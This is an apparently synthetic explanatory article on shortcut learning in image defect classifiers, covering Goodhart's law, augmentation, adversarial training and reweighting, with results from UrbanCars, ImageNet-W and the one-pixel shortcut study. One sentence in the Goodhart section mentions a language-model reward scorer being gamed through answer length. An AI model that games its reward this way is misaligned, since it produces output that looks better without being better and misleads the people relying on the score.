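# Proxy failure in defect classifiers trained on narrow image datasets, and the limits of augmentation

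## Proxies, shortcuts and narrow inspection datasets

A defect classifier is a program that takes an image of a manufactured part, a steel sheet or a concrete surface and labels the object as defective or good. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers from example images, so nobody writes a rule for what a scratch looks like. Factories use defect classifiers to remove bad parts from the line, and engineers use them to search photographs of bridges for damage. Developers first score a classifier on images left out of training, and a high score is the usual reason to trust it. But the score measures performance only on images the developer collected, not on the ones the classifier sorts in use.

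### Building and scoring a classifier

The developer collects photographs of parts, and people label each one, in the simplest case as defective or good. The developer then splits the images at random into three sets. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (Carvalho, Durupt and Grandvalet, 2023) gives the usual proportions as 50 to 70 per cent for training, 15 to 30 per cent for choosing between versions of the model, and 15 to 30 per cent for a final test that the developer runs once. This last portion is the held-out test set.

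Training adjusts a network f to make its average loss over the training images as small as possible. For an image x with label y, the loss ℓ(f(x), y) is large when the output f(x) puts a high probability on the wrong label. The training procedure works out which small change to each adjustable number in the network would lower the average loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the loss formula includes the image and its label, but not which part of the image produced the output. A network that responds to cracks therefore gets the same loss as one that responds to something that happens to accompany cracks, provided that their outputs agree.

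Carvalho and colleagues describe the test data as analogous to the images that the classifier will receive on production lines. How well the test results predict performance in production depends heavily on that analogy. The test images are new to the classifier, but they come from the same camera, the same weeks and often the same batch of parts as the training images, which may not be true of images from next year's production.

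Accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier gets right, is a bad score to use when good parts far outnumber defective ones. KolektorSDD, a public set of photographs of electrical commutators, has 399 images, of which 52 show a defect. A program that passes every part as good is 87 per cent accurate on this set but detects no defects.

The false negative rate is the share of defective items that the classifier passes as good, and recall is the share that it catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real defects. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either of them is low. The test set of KolektorSDD2, a later collection in colour, has 110 defective images and 894 good ones. A classifier that flags 120 of these images, 99 of them correctly, has a recall of 90 per cent, a precision of 82.5 per cent and an F1 of 0.86. Its accuracy is 96.8 per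 cent, even though it passes one in ten defective items as good.

Many classifiers give each image a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the part counts as defective. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random defective image scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Carvalho and colleagues caution that AUROC measures performance across all thresholds rather than at the one the factory uses, and that it is unreliable when the sample contains very few defects. If a dimmer lamp lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold lets more defective parts through.

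### Why inspection collections are narrow

Photographs of defects are scarce because factories try to avoid making defective parts. KolektorSDD2 has 3,335 images, of which 356 show defects. The NEU Surface Defect Database, a popular set of images of hot-rolled steel, has 1,800 small pictures of six defect types and none of defect-free steel. It is also cheapest to collect all the images in one place, with one product, one camera and one lamp. A dataset is narrow if it draws on few products, cameras, sites or lighting setups. Carvalho and colleagues note that the two Kolektor sets came with no precise account of how the pictures were taken, although camera, surroundings and lighting could all affect the results considerably. They recommend images from real production over artificial ones, because real images include the disturbances of a working line. That seems right, but images from a single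 line include only the disturbances found on that line.

When defects are scarce, a model can be trained without them. An anomaly detector learns only from defect-free images and scores how much each new image differs from them. Applying a threshold to the score turns the detector into a defect classifier. The MVTec Anomaly Dataset suits this approach because all 3,629 of its training images show good items. It has 5,354 images in total, across 15 categories such as screws and carpet.

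Narrow datasets are harmful because they leave the task underspecified, meaning that several quite different rules fit the few images equally well. For example, a factory might photograph good castings on the conveyor and rejected ones later at a repair bench, where the lamp is brighter. Every defective casting then appears in a bright image and every good one in a darker image, so a classifier could label the whole dataset correctly using either brightness or cracks.

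*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey by researchers in Darmstadt, describes two sources of such coincidences. Some exist in the world before anyone takes a picture, such as cows mostly standing on grass. Others, like the bench lamp, come from how people gathered the sample. In inspection, the lamp stops predicting anything on the first day of use, when every part is on the conveyor. A coincidence of the first kind, such as a worn roller that both dents a sheet and leaves it shinier, can hold for years at one plant and then fail at the next. The survey also cites a manufacturing case based on sensor readings instead of images, in which models of product quality in sheet-metal work relied on production speed rather than the forces on the metal, which were the relevant factor.

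### Shortcut learning, and why the held-out test misses it

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of the problem. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions, such as real use. The paper sorts possible rules by the tests they pass. Some do not fit the training images. Others fit those images but fail on a held-out test set because they rely on memorised detail. Shortcuts pass the held-out test but fail when the images change in ways that should not matter. The remaining rules keep working after such changes.

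Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once position no longer indicated the shape. The original images could have been separated by at least three features, namely shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images with the original arrangement could never have shown which of the three the network had learned to use.

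This holds for any random split, because the assignment of an image to training or test does not depend on its content or label. The probability of a label given an image is therefore about the same in both sets, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) sets out formally. In the factory with the bright bench, the defective castings in the held-out test set are bright too, so a rule based only on brightness gets a perfect score. The held-out test does catch memorisation, which is its purpose. More images from the same factory would preserve the shortcut and only narrow the error bars on the score. Scale alone does not solve the problem either, since Geirhos and colleagues report that even large and varied datasets usually contain shortcut opportunities.

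The obvious remedy is a test set from another source, but it works only as long as developers don't tune their models on it. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* examined a benchmark for programs that answer questions about pictures, with a test set deliberately given different answer frequencies from the training set. Researchers had used that test set to choose between versions of their models, and many of their methods exploited the fact that common training answers were rare in the test. A baseline that drew its answers at random beat the best published results on some types of question. Images from a second factory would likewise stop being a reliable test of a defect classifier if its developer tuned on them.

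The 2024 surveys changed the definition of a shortcut in a way that matters for inspection. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier counted a rule as a shortcut only if it failed on changed images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey from Darmstadt, defines a correlation as spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut exists as soon as a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Ye and colleagues require the feature to be "non-predictive" of the label. The Darmstadt survey points out that this excludes features that coincide perfectly with the label, such as the bench lamp.

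The Darmstadt version is more useful. It defines a shortcut as a feature that predicts the label in the training images but is not part of the defect and may not predict the label in use. A core feature is a visible property of the defect itself, such as the dark line of a crack. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut for years without a single bad result. It can also lose accuracy on new images for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as a blurred lens that hides the cracks from any observer. Showing that a classifier relies on a shortcut thus takes different evidence from showing that it loses accuracy on new images.

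### Goodhart's law and its variants

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, and this case has two. The first is accuracy on a held-out test set, which the developer measures in place of how well the classifier catches defects in inspection. The second is the lamp, which the model's output depends on when it should depend on the crack. The developer doesn't notice the second proxy because the test images were taken under the same lamp. Test accuracy can also mislead when the model doesn't rely on the lamp, as with the blurred lens.

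Goodhart's law is the general warning about proxies. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern in past statistics is likely to break down when somebody starts using it for control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to any static AI benchmark, on the grounds that the benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show how a model will do after a distribution shift, when the images in use differ from those in training.

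*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more precisely, as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In its model, someone cannot observe the goal G, so they keep only the states of a system in which a metric M is high. In inspection, the states are the candidate models, M is their accuracy on the collected images, and G is the defects they would catch in use. The paper distinguishes four variants of the effect.

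The regressional variant is the mildest. If M is G plus random noise, then choosing the highest M also favors lucky noise. A developer who tries fifty models and keeps the best scorer will later find that it performs a little worse than its score. The gap is larger with a small test set. With 110 defective images, for example, one lucky catch changes the false negative rate by almost a percentage point. This effect is very common, but it has nothing to do with shortcuts.

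Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between the metric M and the goal G no longer holds. In one form, "model insufficiency", the relation was learned from limited observations and is accurate only near them. Manheim and Garrabrant say that limited data and overly simple models can cause this error in machine learning. Model insufficiency is the closest match to a classifier that has learned to rely on brightness from a few hundred castings.

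The causal variant requires an intervention. In the imaginary factory, a defect sends the casting to the bench, and the bench makes the image bright. If the plant later installs the same lamp everywhere, brightness no longer carries any information about defects. The causal variant therefore also applies when people change the imaging setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models, in which a learned scorer of written answers may come to rely on length because good answers tend to be longer for some other reason. Selecting for a high score then yields long answers that are no better. The cases differ in that selecting on the score produces the long answers, whereas using an inspection classifier does not make the images of castings brighter.

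Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different goals who exploits the proxy, such as a supplier who has worked out which flaws the classifier misses. A classifier that learned to use the lamp as a cue is not an example, because no other party is exploiting the proxy.

### Is this only distribution shift?

There is a reasonable objection to applying Goodhart's law here. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires optimisation to cause the collapse, but the correlation between brightness and defects broke because somebody moved the lamp, which had nothing to do with training. "Distribution shift" is a good name for that. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also objects to widening the law, arguing that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about and that any definition that includes it is very broad.

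The reply is to compare models instead of images. Across all the models a developer might build, accuracy on the collection correlates with performance in inspection, if only because a model that guesses does badly at both. But training searches for the models with the highest accuracy on the collection. Among those, a model that detects cracks and one that detects the lamp score equally well, so accuracy cannot be used to tell which is useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) generalises this argument. Developers want to minimise the loss over every image the classifier will ever process, but they can only minimise a different function, the loss over a finite collection. Far more models fit that collection than fit all the images the classifier will process.

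If two models tied, chance would decide which one training produced, but Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the outcome is not always left to chance. In their deliberately simple task, each example is a list of 300 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. One number, the core feature, always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and matches the label's sign in 90 per cent of the training examples. The remaining 298 are noise. A linear model that used only the core feature would be right every time, in training and afterwards.

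They trained such a model on 1,000 examples by the ordinary method and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. The model classified 100 per cent of the training examples correctly but under 40 per cent of the test examples, where guessing would give 50. Training for 50,000 passes over the data did not help. Minimising the usual loss drives a linear model towards the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary with some margin. Because the shortcut is ten times as large, a small weight on it is enough to classify nine in ten examples correctly, and the model fits the remaining tenth using their noise. The loss therefore falls almost to zero while the model relies less on the core feature than on the shortcut.

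Changing the loss changes the outcome. Puli and colleagues prove that in the same linear task, when there are more training examples than input dimensions, a model that classifies every training example with the same margin depends only on the core feature. Since the data are the same, they cannot be the only cause of shortcut reliance.

The factor of ten was built into the task, and the proof that ordinary training prefers the shortcut requires a large enough factor, though the paper also reports the same dependence in neural networks. The model scored below chance largely because the test reversed the shortcut. It got about 90 per cent right where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent where it did not, so it would have scored near 60 per cent if the shortcut had simply become uninformative. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang,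 2024) calls the law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Which form affects a defect classifier will depend on what happens to the shortcut in use.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a more hopeful result for agents that learn from rewards, where optimizing the proxy helps at first and hurts only past some point. This would suggest stopping training early. Early stopping transfers badly to classifiers because networks typically learn the shortcut first, as Puli and colleagues note from earlier work.

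The objection is therefore partly right. Goodhart's law applies when a core feature was available but the classifier learned the shortcut instead, because optimisation then helped to separate the score from the goal. If the new images are too dark for anyone to see the crack, the law adds nothing to the explanation "distribution shift". An accuracy figure alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

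### Augmentation, adversarial training and four questions

Developers rarely have the money to photograph every part under every lamp, so they use data augmentation, which adds flipped, rotated, brightened or partly erased copies of existing images to the training set with their original labels. Augmentation can weaken a shortcut only if the alteration breaks the link between the shortcut feature and the label.

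Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies them. The changes are often invisible to people. Geirhos and colleagues regard such examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the changes disturb patterns that predict the label well but that humans do not use. Adversarial training generates the examples against the model as it trains, in the hope that the model comes to depend less on such patterns. The method is unrelated to adversarial Goodhart, despite the similar name.

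Published cases differ in nearly everything, and four questions make them comparable.

1. What did the researchers score? Accuracy, F1 and AUROC can all look healthy while the false negative rate, which counts the defects that get through, does not.
2. What changed between the training images and the images in use? It may be the lamp, the camera, the product, the site or the software that prepares the picture, and often it is several at once.
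3. What augmentation did they apply, and did it vary the thing that later changed? Flipped copies do nothing for a classifier that will meet a dimmer lamp.
4. Does the evidence show reliance on a shortcut, or only a drop in accuracy? To show reliance, someone has to change the suspected feature and leave the defect as it was: a sound casting that the classifier calls defective as soon as it lies under the bench lamp would do. A lower score on another plant's images is compatible with a shortcut, and just as compatible with cracks that are fainter there.

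## Augmentation tested on planted shortcuts

Testing a factory's classifier for shortcuts is hard because nobody knows beforehand which feature to change. The test is much easier when researchers add the shortcut to the images or label every image for it, because they can then remove it or pair it with the wrong class and see whether the output changes. Most such experiments use photographs of cars, birds and household objects rather than castings, but they provide the clearest evidence of how augmentation affects shortcuts.

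### When augmentation removes a shortcut

Augmentation breaks the link between a shortcut and the label only if it makes the shortcut equally common in both classes of the augmented training set. An alteration that leaves the shortcut intact does not change that link. An alteration that damages the core feature more than the shortcut increases the classifier's reliance on the shortcut, because it widens the shortcut's advantage as a predictor.

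In a hypothetical example, half of the training images show defective parts. The network can read the core feature well enough to get the label right in 90 per cent of images. A small mark in the corner matches the label in 98 per cent, perhaps because software stamped most of the rejects. A classifier that uses only one of the two features makes fewer training errors with the mark, so training favours the mark. If the mark then appears at random in use, a classifier that relies on it is right 50 per cent of the time.

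Flipping an image moves the mark to another corner, and brightening the image lightens it, but both do so in the two classes alike. The presence of the mark still agrees with the label in 98 per cent of images. Now suppose that the augmentation adds or removes the mark by coin toss in a share p of the images. In those images the mark is right half the time, so over the whole set it agrees with the label in a share

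0.98(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.98 − 0.48p

of images. This drops below 0.90 once p exceeds one sixth, and from there on the core feature is the better predictor. But if the augmentation also blurs the images and cuts the core feature to 80 per cent, p has to exceed 0.375. Randomising the mark in a quarter of the images would be enough without the blur and too little with it.

Whether an augmentation works depends on the shortcut. In the toy task of Geirhos and colleagues, stars and moons appeared in different corners, so position predicted shape. Flipping a random half of the images left to right would have made position useless as a cue, because the flip moves every star into a moon's corner. Rotating images by 180 degrees would have left every star in a star's corner, so position would still have predicted shape.

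Real networks combine evidence from several features instead of picking one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this case for a linear classifier. If the features are independent of each other within each class, and the classifier minimises the usual loss on unlimited data, a feature that is right with probability q gets a weight of log(q/(1 − q)). The core feature, at 90 per cent, has a weight of 2.20, and the mark, at 98 per cent, has 3.89. When there are only two features and they disagree, the one with the larger weight determines the prediction, so the threshold of one sixth still holds. But randomising the mark in some of the images only reduces its weight, which reaches zero only when the augmentation randomises the mark in all of them.

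The weight that a planted mark keeps after augmentation matters once there is a second mark. Suppose augmentation randomises each of two marks independently in 40 per cent of images. Each mark then agrees with the label in 78.8 per cent of images and has a log-odds weight of 1.31. The core feature's weight of 2.20 is greater than that of either mark alone, but when both marks are wrong, their combined weight of 2.63 exceeds it.

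### Two shortcuts at once

For years, most benchmarks for shortcut removal contained a single shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built one with two in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image in their UrbanCars set shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a stop sign or a cow) each match the car 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same set, reports 8,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and 1,000 test images. Both cues mislead in only 0.25 per cent of the training images, or about 20. In the test set, neither cue carries any information about the car.

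Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with several methods. Mixup blends two images and their labels. Cutout blanks a random square, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image. CF+F augmentation alters the shortcut cues themselves. Group DRO is a reweighting method that needs shortcut labels. Li and colleagues developed the last method, Last Layer Ensemble, themselves. The table gives percentage accuracy on the usual mix of cues and the change, in percentage points, when one or both cues are misleading.

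| Method | Usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| Mixup | 98.3 | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| AugMix | 98.2 | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F augmentation | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
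| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

After ordinary training, accuracy was 28.4 per cent when the background and the object both pointed to the wrong label, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The cars were no harder to recognise in those pictures, so the low accuracy shows reliance on shortcuts. Mixup, Cutout and AugMix hardly changed the accuracy, as expected from the argument above, because none of them makes the background or the object independent of the label.

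The group DRO row for object labels alone shows the pattern that gave the paper its title. The method nearly eliminated the loss from a misleading object, but the loss from a misleading background doubled. Li and colleagues describe this as mitigating one shortcut while amplifying reliance on another.

Alavi argues instead that the gap for one shortcut can widen because the network has lost a second shortcut that pointed to the correct class, even if it relies on the first no more than before. For example, a core feature at 90 per cent has a vote of 2.20, and two cues at 95 per cent, the background and the object, have votes of 2.94 each. When only the background points to the wrong class, the object's vote cancels the background's, and the core feature's vote gives the correct class. Without the object's vote, the background outweighs the core feature by 2.94 to 2.20, and the image is misclassified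 although the background's vote has not changed.

In this model, covering one more shortcut (randomising it in every training image) never lowers accuracy on the worst group, in which every uncovered cue misleads. The group DRO figures fit this, since with object labels only, accuracy when both cues misled rose from under 30 per cent to 40.8 per cent. CutMix doesn't fit, because its accuracy on those images fell to 10.1 per cent, which the loss of a helpful cue cannot explain. One possible explanation is that, as in the blurred case of the worked example, the pasted rectangles damage the car in the centre more than the background around it.

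### A watermark on cartons

The same researchers also found an unplanted shortcut in ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that was for years the standard test for image classifiers. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. ResNet-50 classified 48 per cent of those validation pictures correctly, compared with 76 per cent across all classes.

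A drop in accuracy alone does not show that a network relies on the watermark, so Li and colleagues laid a similar one over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. The watermark covers part of each object, which could explain some of the fall, but not why accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points or why the average probability assigned to "carton" over all images rose from 0.07 per cent to more than 7 per cent. Larger models with more training data did better, but none was free of the effect. Accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points for versions of CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images or more. LAION, one of the collections used to train those versions, also includes watermarked cartons, so collecting more images of the same kind had reproduced the shortcut.

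General-purpose augmentation helped a little. ResNet-50 models trained from scratch with Mixup, Cutout, CutMix or AugMix lost between 15 and 19 points of accuracy on ImageNet-W, against 26.7 for the ordinary version. Retraining only the final layer of an ordinary network with the same augmentations left the drop at roughly 25 points. An augmentation that pasted watermarks onto random training images cut that drop to 5.8 points and reduced the gain on cartons from 30 points to 14.

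They also tried augmentations aimed at other shortcuts. Swapping textures or backgrounds raised the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, which they count as another case of amplification. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect.

### A shortcut of one pixel

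Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, planted a shortcut of a single pixel in each training image. To protect privacy, they wanted to make photographs useless for training through changes too slight for people to notice. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. For each class, their program tried every pixel position with eight extreme colours, or 8,192 combinations, and chose the one that differed most strongly and most consistently from the original images. It then gave that pixel that colour in every training image of the class. The pixel was a perfect shortcut to the class and left the objects in the pictures practically untouched.

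ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, scored 94.0 per cent on unaltered test images after training on clean data, but 15.6 per cent after training on the altered images. Guessing would give 10 per cent. The standard training recipe already included random crops and flips, which did not prevent the drop. Using a larger network did not help either, as networks of one family with 0.37 million to 146 million parameters all scored between 14 and 22 per cent.

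To find out what the network had learned, Wu and colleagues shuffled the pixel changes among the images, so that most images carried a change made for a different image. The network then predicted the class that matched the pixel change in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for a network trained on clean images. This shows that the first network relied on the pixel changes, which answers the fourth question in the previous section.

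They compared the pixel with an older kind of planted shortcut, a faint noise pattern across the whole image that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions and colour changes. The adversarial training also used a limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean training images | One-pixel shortcut | Faint noise |
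|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| Mixup | 94.75 | 33.13 | 38.18 |
| Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 25.83 |
| RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 51.66 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86 | 79.70 | 36.26 |
| Adversarial training | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 |
| Adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.50 | 44.86 | 85.06 |

Adversarial training completely removed the faint-noise shortcut, because the adversary may change every pixel by as much as the noise did. It had no effect on the shortcut that used a pixel whose contrast is far above the adversary's limit. Cutout sometimes blanks that pixel, which breaks its link with the label in those images, but a pattern spread over the whole picture survives outside the blanked square.

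*One-Pixel Shortcut* claims in its abstract that neither adversarial training nor strong augmentation could erase the pixel. The figures support this for adversarial training, but the claim is too strong for augmentation, since RandAugment and Cutout together brought accuracy back to 79.7 per cent. Altering four pixels per image made recovery harder, and accuracy under RandAugment fell to 33.5 per cent.

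Cutout erases the pixel from some training images rather than randomising it, so the pixel still always indicates the correct class wherever it survives. A network can therefore learn to use the pixel when it is present and the object when it is missing. The test images contained no such pixels, so a network that scored 79.7 per cent might still follow the pixel if it appeared on the wrong object. In a factory, such a network could cope with a stamp that disappears after data collection but misclassify good parts if the stamp later shows up on them.

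### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The networks in those experiments are several years old, but newer designs do not seem safer. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, planted shortcuts that revealed the class by position and by intensity, then tested each network with and without them. Convolutional networks, the older design that includes the ResNets, were less likely to depend entirely on the planted cue when trained with small update steps. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, made almost no use of the real content when a shortcut was available. Wu and colleagues saw a similar result in 2022, when two compact transformers trained on one-pixel images scored about 18 per cent.

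Alavi ran the experiment closest to the corner-mark example that used a real network. ResNet-18 was trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 4,000 images of each. Every image carried a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, and each of these planted cues agreed with the label 95 per cent of the time. The network scored 99.2 per cent on test images from the same distribution, but 0.0 per cent on the group of images where it did worst. It could get about 73 per cent right using the animal alone, so all four cues were better predictors than the core feature, as in the worked example.

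The experiment then tested all 16 subsets of the four cues, randomising the chosen cues in every training image. With all four covered, accuracy on the worst group rose to 70.9 per cent, close to the maximum achievable from the animal alone. Covering only some cues did not teach the network to ignore the others, and it shifted errors between groups. When the augmentation covered an additional cue, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where that cue had indicated the correct class and a cue still uncovered was misleading. In a version with eight cues, covering four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only uncovered cues were misleading.

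A companion test used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, with a stock-photo watermark as a second cue. Ordinary training gave 66.5 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Randomising the background raised this to 93.4, randomising the watermark to 85.8, and randomising both to 98.2. Edits drawn at random from the same library, with the same training budget, reached 76.3. The library included irrelevant edits such as flips, and a harmful one that pasted in the wrong bird. The random-edit result is probably typical of augmentation chosen without considering which shortcut it should remove.

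Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to formulate the claims, draft the proofs and write the code, which is a reason to replicate the work. However, the simulations matched the theory's predicted direction of change in 99.4 per cent of 19,200 combinations of covered cues and image groups.

### When the shortcut can be named

Most of these failures come from general-purpose augmentation, but a developer who knows the shortcut can target it directly. This worked for the watermark on ImageNet and for the backgrounds in the bird images. Last Layer Ensemble extends the idea to several shortcuts. It trains a separate final layer for each type of augmentation on top of shared features. It also trains a small classifier that estimates which kind of change an image has undergone and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading from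 69.2 to 5.9 points. The method needs a list of the shortcuts and an augmentation for each, but it doesn't need each image to be labeled with the cues it contains.

However, a targeted edit must change its target without damaging the core feature. Alavi measured both kinds of failure. To imitate edits that damage the core feature, the bird experiment pasted in a bird of the other class and kept the old label. When the edits covered only the background, such errors in 5 per cent of edited images cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. An automatic image editor working from text instructions had the opposite problem. It rarely damaged the object, but only 14 to 43 per cent of the background edits that passed the automatic check changed the type of background. In the worked example's terms, p was much smaller than the developer would have believed. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy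 was 72.0 per cent with these generated edits and 94.1 per cent with exact ones.

Some shortcuts are hard to name because people cannot see them. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies for fine detail. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues planted a fixed set of frequencies in one class of synthetic images and removed it from the others in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* ResNet-18 lost less than two points in recognising that class when the researchers deleted two of the four frequency bands, so it needed only part of the planted pattern. They report that, on natural images, AugMix, AutoAugment (a learned mixture of standard alterations) and training on pictures with swapped textures could not fully prevent such frequency shortcuts.

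*DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) targets these shortcuts directly. It first removes frequencies one by one to find which ones a trained network needs for each class. Then, while training a new network, it filters 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the images so that each keeps only the frequencies important to some other class. The labels stay the same, so those frequencies are no longer a reliable sign of the class they came from.

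On CIFAR-10, filtering half of the images left ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images at about 92 per cent and raised its accuracy on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 77.5 to 81.4 per cent. AugMix alone reached 83.5 per cent on the corrupted images, and the two together reached 84.6. Accuracy on corrupted images doesn't measure how much of the gain came from weaker reliance on shortcuts.

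A factory that sorts parts into good and defective would have to change the method before using it. With ten classes, a filtered image of a truck may keep the frequencies of any of the nine other classes. With only two, a filtered image would always keep the frequencies of the opposite class, so the frequencies would still predict the label perfectly among filtered images, only in reverse. Filtering every image, and choosing between the two classes' filters at random with equal probability, would avoid this.

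One named shortcut in quality inspection is the background. Patterned fabric makes flaws hard to see, and a network may learn the pattern instead of the flaw. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal deep learning for explainable vision-based quality inspection under visual interference*, intervene on the network's internal features instead of the pixels. They use the difference between the features of two sub-networks to separate the defect from its background. Their method reached 94.09 and 93.95 per cent accuracy on two fabric datasets, better than the inspection models they compared it with. Heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence the output, fell on the defects.

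That is encouraging, but neither measuring accuracy nor inspecting heat maps is an intervention. A more direct test would move the same flaw onto a different fabric and check that the classifier's answer stays the same. Heat maps are also weak evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, describe gradient-based explanations, which include Grad-CAM, as only weakly faithful to what a network does.

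Chen and colleagues try to counter the shortcut without specifying it. Their program searches each training image for the regions whose removal pushes the network towards a competing class. It fills those regions with blur or an average colour, keeps the label, and trains the network on the result, so the network has to rely on other evidence. With CLIP, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18.0 on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes.

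This method suits objects with several recognisable parts, such as a swan, which a person can still identify by its neck or wings when the head is hidden. A scratched steel sheet may have no other sign of the defect. If the program blurs the scratch and keeps the label "defective", it damages the core feature and trains the network to rely on something else. The method checks that the altered image keeps its meaning, and its success on defect images would depend almost entirely on that check.

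### Reweighting and regularisation

Group reweighting keeps the images unchanged but changes how much each one counts in training. The developer sorts the training images by label and shortcut, then gives the rare combinations more weight. In the worked example, the corner mark disagrees with the label in 20 of every 1,000 images. If each of those counts 49 times as much as each of the other 980, the mark agrees with the label for exactly half of the total weight and no longer helps predict it. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, giving more to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

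Group DRO and group balancing both need a shortcut label on every training image. With labels for both cues, group DRO reduced the worst accuracy loss on UrbanCars from 69.2 to 16.4 points. Balancing is a cruder method that discards images until all groups are the same size. It reduced the loss to 6.3 points, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1 per cent, which is not surprising if balancing leaves about 80 of the 8,000 images. With labels for the object cue only, balancing lost 60.2 points when the background was misleading.

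Other methods guess the missing labels from a model that has trained only briefly, assuming that its mistakes reveal the images that go against the shortcut. Li and colleagues found that the result depends on when the training stops. After one pass through UrbanCars, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of validation images and the object in 60.6 per cent. After two passes, both figures were near 71 per cent. When EIIL, one of the guessing methods, used the one-pass model, its accuracy fell by 4.2 points with a misleading background and 24.7 points with a misleading object. With the two-pass model, the drops were 21.5 and 6.8 points. A developer who did not know about both cues would have no reason to prefer either stopping point. The tests of these methods also still used labels, because the researchers chose the final version of every UrbanCars model by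 its worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set.

A more basic problem for narrow datasets is that reweighting needs counterexamples. In Alavi's set of cats and dogs, all four cues mislead in about six images per million, so 8,000 training images would be expected to contain none. On the worst group, Group DRO reached 34.4 per cent accuracy, DFR, which retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data, reached 43.6, and randomising the cues by editing reached about 71. In the imaginary factory with the bright bench, the dataset has no images of good castings under the bench lamp, so reweighting cannot help. Augmentation could create that missing group by brightening images of good castings.

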